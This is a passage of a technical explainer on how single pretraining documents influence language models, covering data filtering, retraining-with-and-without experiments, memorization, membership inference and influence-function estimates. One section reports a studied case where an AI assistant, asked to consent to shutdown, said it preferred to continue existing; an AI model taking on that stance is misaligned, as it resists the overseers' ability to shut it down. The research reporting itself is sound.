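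Mohri and colleagues also added text worse than ordinary web pages, using random strings in one test and documents with their words shuffled in another. Large models that trained for long enough tolerated such text and sometimes benefited from it. Adding shuffled documents totaling twice the original 670 million tokens lowered the average loss on normal text for a model with 330 million parameters.

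This result complicates the conclusion about ordinary discarded pages. A shuffled document still preserves which words tend to occur together, so the model may learn something from it. But extra text of almost any kind may also stop a model from memorising a small sample it is trained on many times. Mohri and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit of low-quality text comes from this second effect. If most of it does, a lower loss doesn't prove that the model learned much from the content of the discarded pages.

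### Why large models can tolerate bad text

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text in parts of the network that do not interfere with the parts it uses for good text, but that a small model lacks the room to do this. They illustrate the idea with a much simpler model, which predicts a list of numbers $Y$ by multiplying another list $X$ by a matrix. The matrix has rank at most $r$, so it can hold at most $r$ independent patterns.

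Suppose that the training data mixes several tasks, each with its own pattern, and that the inputs of different tasks never overlap. The lowest possible average squared error is then

$$\min_{U,V}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y - UV^{\top}X\rVert^2 = \sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \xi\rVert^2$$

The matrix is $UV^{\top}$, $\rho$ is the number of patterns in the data, and $\xi$ is noise that no model can predict. The numbers $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_\rho$ measure how much each pattern matters, which depends partly on how common its task is. The best matrix of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ most important patterns, and each pattern it leaves out adds $\sigma_j^2$ to the error.

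For example, let ordinary prose have $\sigma^2 = 5$, advertisements 3 and local history 1. A model with room for two patterns learns prose and advertisements. Filtering out the advertisements would help this model by making room for local history. A model with room for all three gains nothing from the filter.

This explains how bad text can be harmless, but not how it can help, since the tasks in the example share nothing. It also assumes unlimited data and a model that can always distinguish the tasks. Mohri and colleagues found a case where the second assumption fails. At the first token of a document, a model has no evidence of whether the words that follow will be in order. The model trained with the extra shuffled text lost its advantage on that token.

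False statements are a more serious problem, because they can look just like true ones. Enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would presumably teach a model the wrong capital. Mohri and colleagues work out when a filter helps in a simplified model that answers each question according to the share of relevant training text behind each answer. Let $q$ be the share that supports the right answer, and let $f_{\text{right}}$ and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ be the fractions of right and wrong text that the filter keeps. Filtering then lowers the penalty on the right answer by

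$$-\log\left(q + (1-q)\,\frac{f_{\text{wrong}}}{f_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

If 90% of the relevant text is right, even a perfect filter lowers the penalty by only about 0.1 nats. A filter that keeps 2% of the right text and 4% of the wrong text raises it by about the same amount. Filters that judge style could also keep a larger share of the wrong text when accurate information appears on badly written pages.

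Mohri and colleagues estimated $q$ by searching Common Crawl for documents with keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects and having a language model, GPT-5 mini, judge whether each document supported or contradicted the right answer. Most did neither. Of the others, far more supported it than contradicted it, by 2.03 to 0.14 on average in astronomy and 2.80 to 0.23 in medical genetics. In world religions, none contradicted it. This is mildly reassuring about textbook facts, but a small survey of four academic subjects is poor evidence about topics that attract deliberate falsehoods, such as diets or elections.

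### How much compute it would take

Mohri and colleagues extended their crossing points to the full 240-trillion-token Common Crawl pool to estimate how much training compute it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. They made one estimate by assuming that developers train on 600 tokens per parameter and another by assuming four passes over the pool. Both were about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. The largest training run they cite used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, 2,000 times less, and they quote a forecast of runs of $10^{29}$ FLOPs by 2030.

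The trend lines fit the measured points closely but extend far beyond them. By the usual estimate of compute, $10^{30}$ FLOPs at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The largest model in the experiments had 7 billion, and the largest sample was 1/24,000 of the full pool. A slight bend in the trend could move the crossing point by orders of magnitude. The agreement between the two methods adds little confidence, since both use the same measurements.

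The projection also covers only the last step, from RefinedWeb to no filter. The Apple results suggest that developers would have reason to loosen stricter filters, such as DCLM-Baseline, much earlier.

Discarded text can contribute little per unit of compute and still contribute something. There is good evidence that it contributes little at the budgets researchers have tested, which justifies discarding most of the web while good text is still plentiful. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues are evidence against the stronger claim that it contributes nothing, at least for average loss, but they do not show that any particular discarded page is valuable.

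Their experiments also leave out much of how developers build models today. They stop at pretraining, so they do not show whether the advantage of unfiltered text would survive post-training. The pool dates from before 2023 and probably contains little AI-generated text, which is likely more common in newer crawls. All the models are dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Mohri and colleagues caution that such models might need more carefully chosen data.

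The closest thing to an independent test so far is in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), for which Jha, Li and colleagues trained models on mixtures of raw and filtered DCLM text. When the amount of repetition was the same, more filtered text always gave better results. But one pass over the raw text beat 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline. Those are fairly similar amounts of training text, because the filter shrinks the text about fortyfold. Jha and colleagues think a filter between these extremes would probably beat both. This supports the idea that heavy repetition eventually harms a model more than poor text does, but it doesn't test training on everything with abundant compute, because the models used only 80 million parameters per token and trained on about 1.6 billion tokens.

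Jha and colleagues also found that repetition harms mixture-of-experts models sooner than dense ones. Small mixture-of-experts models got clearly worse after four repetitions, compared with eight for small dense models, and lost their usual advantage at 32. Developers of such models may therefore run short of good text earlier, which would be a reason to filter less strictly. The models were no more sensitive to repetition when trained on raw text than on filtered text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the damage from repetition. But neither dropout nor any other technique fully matched training on fresh text, so fresh text seems to do more than prevent memorisation.

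Some discarded text is useful even at today's training budgets. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, a report from Amazon, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) sorted a private web corpus into 200 bands by a conventional quality score. Production training draws mainly on the top band. The researchers selected pages from the next nine bands by other properties, such as whether the information stays valid over time and how much reasoning the page contains. With the same amount of training, models trained on the best selection outperformed models trained on the whole top band by 6.7% on reasoning and 13.7% on coding, measured by the loss on correct answers. A selection from still lower bands, which developers often discard entirely, also beat the top band on coding.

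This supports better filters rather than training on everything, but the new filters can also remove useful text. When Varshney and colleagues kept only pages whose content does not depend on a particular place or culture, the models improved at reasoning and coding but got slightly worse on MMLU. The researchers attribute the loss to missing text on subjects such as law, social science and regional history. Such a filter would remove text like a page about the history of one village.

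## Measuring one document's effect by training with and without it

Researchers can measure a page's counterfactual effect directly by training a model with and without it, but they rarely do, even with small models.

One reason is the compute required. Speck and Shepard needed 9.8 hours for each training run of a 124-million-parameter model. By the usual estimate, such a run takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. The largest run that Mohri and colleagues cite used more than 200 million times as much compute.

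The other reason is that training runs are hard to repeat exactly. Graphics processors (GPUs) may add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order. *Rewriting History* reports that repeated runs with the same starting point and data gave different results, and attributes this to noise from spreading the work across GPUs. Small differences can also grow. Ten steps after Speck and Shepard replaced a row of text, the training loss was within 0.0001 nats of an untouched run's. Ninety steps later, the gap was over 100 times as large. A clean test therefore has to keep every other operation identical.

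### One passage in one batch

Speck and Shepard trained 32 models from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using GPT-2, an older OpenAI design. For each of eight random seeds, they trained four models that were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch for three of the models and left the batch unchanged for the fourth, the twin.

The new rows shared the same surrounding text but contained different 194-token passages. One passage told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, a drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on the Beatles' 1964 tour and whose name appears four times in the training text. Another described Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist whose name never appears there. The third was random keyboard characters.

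To separate the effect of a passage from that of the rest of the row, the researchers compared models trained on one prose passage with models trained on the other. Fifty steps after the replacement, models predicted the passage they had trained on better than the other models did, by 0.039 nats per token for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol. The gains appeared in all eight seeds. They are small, since 0.04 nats raises a probability of 1% to about 1.04%.

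At the end of training, the estimated advantages were 0.0095 nats for Harrington and −0.0093 for Nicol, and neither was distinguishable from zero. How much this tells us depends on the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting. With eight pairs of runs and the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

$$\text{MDE} \approx (2.36 + 0.90)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 1.15\,\sigma$$

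where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference across seeds. The 2.36 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.90 is the extra margin needed to clear it 80% of the time.

For the Harrington passage, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) was 0.025 nats, so the experiment would probably have detected the early advantage of 0.039 nats if it had lasted. For the Nicol passage, the MDE was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the early advantage, so the final measurement cannot show whether that advantage faded.

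The experiment covers one small model, one collection of text and one pair of prose passages. The replacement also came only 2% of the way through training, so the effect had plenty of time to disappear. Speck and Shepard found no detectable difference between the effects of the two prose passages. But Nicol's story is both true and mentioned elsewhere in the corpus, so a single pair could not have separated the effect of truth from the effect of familiarity.

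### Why moving the parameters is not the same as changing behaviour

Replacing a single row had a very large effect by one measure, the straight-line distance between two models when each model's parameters are treated as the coordinates of a point. At the end of training, models with a replaced row were on average 235 units from their twins. Twins with different seeds were 533 units apart, so replacing one row moved the parameters 44.1% as far as changing the seed did.

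The loss barrier gives a very different result. To calculate it, Speck and Shepard mixed the parameters of two models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, in 21 different proportions and measured the loss $L$ of each mixture on text that neither model had trained on. The barrier is how far the loss rises above a straight line between the two models' own losses:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\big) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_1) - \alpha L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

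A low barrier means two models lie in the same basin, a region of parameter settings that all work about equally well. The barrier averaged 0.148 nats between a changed model and its twin and 4.93 nats between twins with different seeds, a ratio of 3.0%.

Distance is misleading because many changes to the parameters do not affect the output. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes many parameters but leaves the network's predictions exactly the same. Random characters also moved the parameters about as far as prose did, so distance did not depend on the content of the text. For the Harrington models, the distance from the twin was only 1.4 at step 249, when the passage's effect was clear, and 237 by the end, when the effect was no longer detectable.

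The barrier also depends on how models arrange their internal units, not just on how they behave. Models trained with different seeds learn similar functions but arrange these units differently, so averaging their parameters can produce a network that barely works. This inflates the barrier between seeds, so the 3.0% does not mean that behaviour changed by 3%. Loss on ordinary text is a more direct check, and it differed by only 0.0004 nats between the two prose conditions, well within the noise.

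### Whether one exposure leaves a lasting trace

A larger experiment suggests that a single exposure can leave a trace too small for Speck and Shepard to have detected. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's published run served as the comparison, so they had to train only one new model.

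They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well the model already predicted them. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. For a document $d$, the gain is

$$\tau(d) = \ell_{\text{new}}(d) - \ell_{\text{twin}}(d)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The effect of training on a document is its gain minus the gain of its partner.

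The main analysis used 4,832 pairs in which the model had not seen the chosen document before and trained on it once. At the end of midtraining, the average effect was 0.022 nats per token, and the document used in training had the higher gain in 85% of pairs. An effect of this size would have been below the minimum detectable effect for both of Speck and Shepard's passages. After the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the effect remained.

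Banaei and colleagues also tracked the effect over time. The effect depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and falls to zero during midtraining.

| When the document went in | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% |

Early documents had a stronger effect than late ones at first, but they lost most of it, while late documents kept more of theirs. Both groups ended at about 0.018 nats, so anyone who tested only the finished model would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten nothing. The true losses are probably somewhat larger than those measured, because the first measurement typically came about 500 steps after insertion, when some of the effect had already faded.

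The average effect across documents is much easier to detect than the effect of any one document. Even with an otherwise identical model trained without the document for comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training.

The new model trained on all 7,814 chosen documents, so this test also didn't isolate the effect of a single document. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the model's predictions improved by about 0.042 nats per token even on papers it never trained on. Training on a particular paper improved predictions of that paper by only another 0.023. A model may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of a page from thousands of similar pages.

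### How facts build up and fade

A model can get slightly better at predicting a document without learning the facts in it. In an earlier experiment, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested knowledge more directly. With GPT-4's help, they wrote passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted the passages into the training batches. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

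At every step, the researchers measured the probability of a key phrase at the end of a test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. The probability rose soon after each exposure and then declined. It rose most for sentences copied from the passage and least for those that required combining statements. A model therefore seems to learn a fact through many small gains, each followed by partial forgetting.

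The forgetting was roughly logarithmic. If $R(t)$ is the share of the improvement left $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, then

$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The model forgets as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The constant $a$ measures the speed of forgetting. In the 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 500 billion tokens, $a$ for exact sentences was 0.25 after training on identical copies and 0.21 after training on paraphrases.

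The larger model learned more from each exposure, but models further along in pretraining did not. With batches one-sixteenth the usual size, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the models forgot faster.

Chang and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a fact that comes up too rarely, however long it trains, because it loses what it gained from each exposure before the next. This learnability threshold would help explain why models know little about obscure subjects. But the threshold is an extrapolation. It assumes that the formula for forgetting holds until the whole gain is lost, and the researchers followed the models for only about 2,000 steps. The results from Banaei and colleagues also suggest that a model might forget much less of a page seen near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

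### Training many models on random subsets

Pairs of runs are an expensive way to find out which documents matter most. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used a cheaper design, in which the same set of models measures every document at once. They define the counterfactual memorization of a document $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

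Here $S$ is a random subset of the training set, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of the tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The first term averages over subsets that contain $x$, and the second over subsets that do not.

For each of three datasets, the researchers took about 2 million documents and trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training text of about 100 models and absent from about 300, and comparing these two groups of models gives the document's score. The same 400 models can be used to score all 2 million documents, whereas removing the documents one at a time would have taken 2 million extra training runs. Averaging over many models also cancels much of the randomness that would hide a document's effect if only two models were compared.

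The highest scores went to unusual text, such as tables, passages in capital letters and pages that mix languages. A news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, meaning models trained on it predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models trained without it. Two reports on stock options, written from the same template, scored only 0.036 each. Near-duplicates lower a document's score because models trained without the document can learn much of the same text from them. If a page has nine other copies, a random quarter of the dataset leaves out all nine only about 7.5% of the time ($0.75^9$).

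A high score does not mean that a page is useful. Zhang and colleagues also measured each document's effect on predictions of other texts, and for most test articles no single training document had an effect much above zero. The largest effects, up to 0.38, came from training documents that were almost identical to the test article. When the two were differently worded reports of the same turkey recall, the effect was only 0.036. So a page full of odd formatting can have a large effect on predictions of its own text and almost none on predictions of other texts.

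These scores probably overstate the effect of training on a document once, because the models trained for 60 epochs and began to overfit after about five. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with more typical training. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of samples from C4, and then tried to identify which documents a given model had trained on.

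The method ranked a training document above an unseen one at most 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing, when each model trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The figure was 75% for one model trained for a single epoch on less text than this. Documents from late in training were generally easier to detect, which fits the forgetting in the other experiments.

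Even when a document left a detectable trace in the model, a user could not easily extract its text. Of the 1,000 documents that the method flagged most strongly for one model, 713 had been in its training set. Hayes and colleagues estimated how many attempts it would take to make the model reproduce 50 tokens of one of these documents exactly, given the 50 tokens before them. The easiest document would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

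### Adding or removing the pages about a fact

Most facts appear on many pages, so *Rewriting History* changed whole groups of pages at once. The researchers looked for facts that OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters first got right at a particular point early in pretraining. They edited the training text from just before that point and repeated that stretch of training, which lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

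For a fact such as the capital of France, they replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both France and Paris. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents.

The researchers also tried to teach the models facts early by moving relevant documents forward from the next stretch of training. This raised accuracy, but the models still missed some of the facts, all of which they had learned by the end of that stretch in the original run. Many of the documents mentioned both names without stating the fact.

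For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a keyword search to find the 1,000 best-matching documents for each question and replaced them. The table shows the percentage of questions that the models then answered correctly:

| Benchmark | 1B, original text | 1B, matches replaced | 7B, original text | 7B, matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 84.8 | 46.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 65.3 |
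| SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 80.6 | 50.6 |

The researchers chose only questions that the original models had answered correctly, so the scores on the original text would be 100% if training were perfectly repeatable. After the replacements, the models still scored well above the 25% to 28% they could have got by always choosing the most common answer. They may have learned these answers from earlier text, which the researchers left unchanged, or by combining pages that do not state the answer. The experiment also covers only a short stretch of training, so it cannot show whether a model would have learned the missing facts later.

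*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for 50 facts. Retraining without any of the documents annotated as supporting them lowered accuracy by only 9 percentage points, compared with retraining on all the text. A keyword search found just 76% of those documents, but retraining without everything it selected lowered accuracy by 15 points. Some of the model's accuracy must therefore have come from pages that the annotations did not count as evidence for the facts.

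## Estimating a document's influence without retraining

Retraining a model once for every page in its corpus would take too much computation, so researchers use calculus to estimate a page's effect. They mainly use the influence function, which statisticians devised in the 1970s to measure how much one observation changes an estimate. Calculating it requires only the finished model and the page's text.

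### The formula on five numbers

The smallest possible model has one parameter, $\theta$, and predicts the same number every time. Suppose its training data are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the penalty on a number $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The average penalty is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 6. Without the 10, the mean would be 5, so removing it changes $\theta$ by −1.

The estimate of this change starts with the gradient of the penalty on the 10, which is $\theta - x = 6 - 10 = -4$. The size of this gradient measures how strongly the 10 has been pulling the parameter upwards.

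Next comes the curvature, the rate at which the gradient of the average penalty changes as $\theta$ moves. High curvature means that the data hold the parameter firmly in place, so a given pull moves it less. Here the curvature is 1. The 10 is one of five numbers, so its pull counts for a fifth:

$$\theta_{\text{without }10} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{1} \times (-4) = -0.8$$

The estimate is a fifth too small because it uses the curvature of the loss over all five numbers, although only four determine the parameter after one is removed. With a million numbers, the estimate would be too small by one part in a million.

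Finally, the formula needs the gradient of the output of interest. Suppose that output is the penalty on a test number, 7. Its gradient at $\theta = 6$ is −1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 raises the penalty by $(-1) \times (-0.8) = 0.8$. The actual increase is 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The formula underestimates it because it assumes the penalty changes at a constant rate, but the penalty gets steeper as $\theta$ moves away from 7.

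For a model with many parameters, the three ingredients combine in the same way:

$$m(\theta_{-z}) - m(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the trained parameters, $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without document $z$, and $N$ for the number of documents. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the document, and $\nabla m(\theta)$ is the gradient of the output. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss in every direction, and multiplying by its inverse converts a gradient into a change in the parameters. The document's counterfactual effect is the formula's result with the sign reversed.

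### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert.

The Anthropic estimates mentioned earlier come from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which used an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC ignores curvature that links different layers of the network. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. The researchers also added a constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping, because the formula would otherwise predict enormous parameter changes wherever the loss is nearly flat. They counted only influence that passes through the layers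 that process each token separately. These layers hold most of the parameters, but the estimates leave out what the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, learn from the text.

The other demanding step is computing the gradient of every candidate document, which for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore scanned a sample of at least 10 million passages in most of their experiments, and computed each passage's gradient once and reused it for dozens of outputs. They also tried scanning only a shortlist of passages that share words with the output. This takes less compute, but it misses cases in which a model generalises between texts with few words in common.

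### What the estimates approximate

The formula assumes that training has reached the single best setting of the parameters. But developers usually stop training a neural network before its loss reaches any minimum, and many different settings would work about equally well.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this matters. They trained several small networks, then retrained each one 20 times, leaving out a different random example each time. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and measured changes in test loss for networks that recognise handwritten digits. A perfect estimate would score 1.

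| Network | Retraining from scratch | Adjusting the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The influence estimates were almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining from scratch, but they worked well for logistic regression, a simpler kind of model with a single best solution.

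Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five sources. Two were approximation errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from inverting the matrix inexactly, and both were small. The other three were much larger. Retraining starts from fresh parameters, whereas the formula starts from the finished ones. Damping keeps the estimate close to those finished parameters. When a network has not finished learning, much of the measured change comes from further training rather than from removing the example.

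The right-hand column shows what the formula does approximate. Instead of retraining, the researchers adjusted the finished parameters $\theta$ to new values $\theta'$ that minimise

$$\text{change in predictions on the training data} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\,\ell(z,\theta') \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta' - \theta\rVert^2$$

The middle term rewards a higher loss on document $z$. The other two penalise changes to the model's other predictions and large changes to its parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the damping. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how a trained model would change if it had to fit one document less well while keeping everything else nearly the same.

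This is worth knowing, but it isn't the counterfactual effect. The formula doesn't account for when the model trained on a document, or how that document changed what the model learned from later ones. It would even give a score to a page that was never in the training set.

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates for language models against this adjusted model, using 810 million parameters, not against retraining. They left open how well the adjusted model reflects actual training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. One of their explanations is that parameters can change without a corresponding change in behaviour, which fits the gap that Speck and Shepard found between the two.

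### How influence is spread over documents

In an early study of four language models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most increased the probability of a given answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total estimated positive influence, depending on the answer.

The influence was concentrated, but still spread over more than a handful of passages. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1 nat, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. The researchers plotted scores for eight of the largest model's answers. No passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. These answers contain much more than 1 nat of information, so the model must have drawn on many passages.

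The kind of passage estimated to be most influential also changed with the size of the model. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, said it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew has to leave. Another described a man close to death in a desert.

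Another answer explained why an AI system should not trade harmlessness for helpfulness. The smallest model's example was a comment about parody that happened to contain the phrase "race to the bottom". Its score was 0.681, enough to nearly double the answer's probability. The largest model's example discussed how to design an AI agent's goals and scored 0.126, enough to raise the probability by about 13%. If this pattern holds more widely, a larger model's answers depend more on a page's ideas and less on its exact words.

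Even in the largest model, passages had a significant influence only when phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A page that gives a name and then a description may therefore do little to help a model produce the name when given the description.

These models date from 2023 or earlier and are much less capable than today's. The researchers also examined only pretraining, although the shutdown reply came from a larger model that had been further trained as an assistant. The passages may help explain why the model could give such a reply, but not why post-training made it likely.

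### Facts and procedures

Factual answers and reasoning seem to draw on different kinds of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the influence of 5 million passages (about 2.5 billion tokens) on two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

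The researchers then searched the 500 most influential passages for each question. For the factual questions, they found the answer in these passages 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained answers to intermediate steps in passages outside the top 500.

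Text that demonstrates a method ranked highly for mathematics. Passages that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for others with different numbers. For factual questions, passages' influence scores mostly did not correlate from one question to another.

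Individual passages also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, measured per nat of text in the answer. The scores only partly support the idea that reasoning draws a little from each of very many pages, while facts come from a few. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked passages accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, although Ruis and colleagues warn that this could be noise.

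The sample is a more serious limitation, because if the models had learned their arithmetic from a few rare pages, a random 2.5 billion tokens would probably have missed those pages. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the passages they found were clearly relevant and the same ones kept appearing for similar questions. The experiment also covers only simple mathematics and predates today's reasoning models, which learn much of their problem-solving through reinforcement learning.

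### Pages that state a fact and pages that affect its recall

Scoring only a sample of the training data also makes it hard to tell whether a page missing from the results had little influence or was never scored. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided this problem by scoring every passage that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. The training set was the English part of C4, with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, makes this possible by compressing each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, though the compressed gradients still fill 87 terabytes.

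For each of about 5,400 facts, the researchers retrieved ten passages with TrackStar and ten with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. They measured how often at least one of a method's ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
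|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding pages that state a fact, but the pages TrackStar chose did more to raise the model's probability of producing it. In a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised that probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

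Many of the influential passages helped the model guess a fact without stating it. When the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. When it completed a sentence about the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam. Such text can teach a model which names belong to which places, or what kind of answer usually follows.

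However, the extra-training test favours TrackStar, because one training step moves the parameters along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar chooses passages whose gradients line up with the answer's. The test also measures what a passage would add to the finished model rather than what it contributed during the original training. If the model learned a common fact early in training, the pages it learned from may now have small gradients because the model already predicts them well. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest this is one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts.

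The two kinds of page overlapped more in larger models and later in training, though the overlap was still far from complete at 8 billion parameters. Better models may rely more on text that states a fact.

### Testing the rankings by retraining

Two more recent studies tested influence rankings more strictly by retraining small models without the relevant text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences relevant to the tested facts. They kept only facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, so the first model probably learned them from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both names in a fact, such as Paris and France.

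At best, 35% did in one corpus and 26% in the other. With a method closely related to EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the names and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences with one name may deserve their high ranking. The researchers had also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare, so those sentences may have helped to teach the fact. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which look like artefacts. They probably ranked highly because the method gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

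The method did better on some grammatical patterns. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", only 30% did, whereas keyword search found the pattern every time.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, report more favorable results for influence rankings. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contain it, ranked the rest by influence, removed the top 60,000 (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained.

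Removing the influential sentences for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop appeared for all 15 patterns and in all five sets of models. Removing one pattern's influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern, but by only 0.3 points on other patterns.

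This is good evidence that a ranking can pick out a large group of sentences that matters for one ability, at least in small models. It doesn't show that the ranking is right about any particular sentence. The models also trained for 40 epochs, far more than usual for a large model, so each sentence had many chances to affect the model.

### Influence without a chosen output

All of these scores depend on the output that a researcher picks. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, tried to avoid that choice by asking how far each piece of text moves a model towards the parameters it will have at the end of training. If $\theta_t$ is the position before step $t$ and $\theta_T$ is the final one, the contribution of that step is

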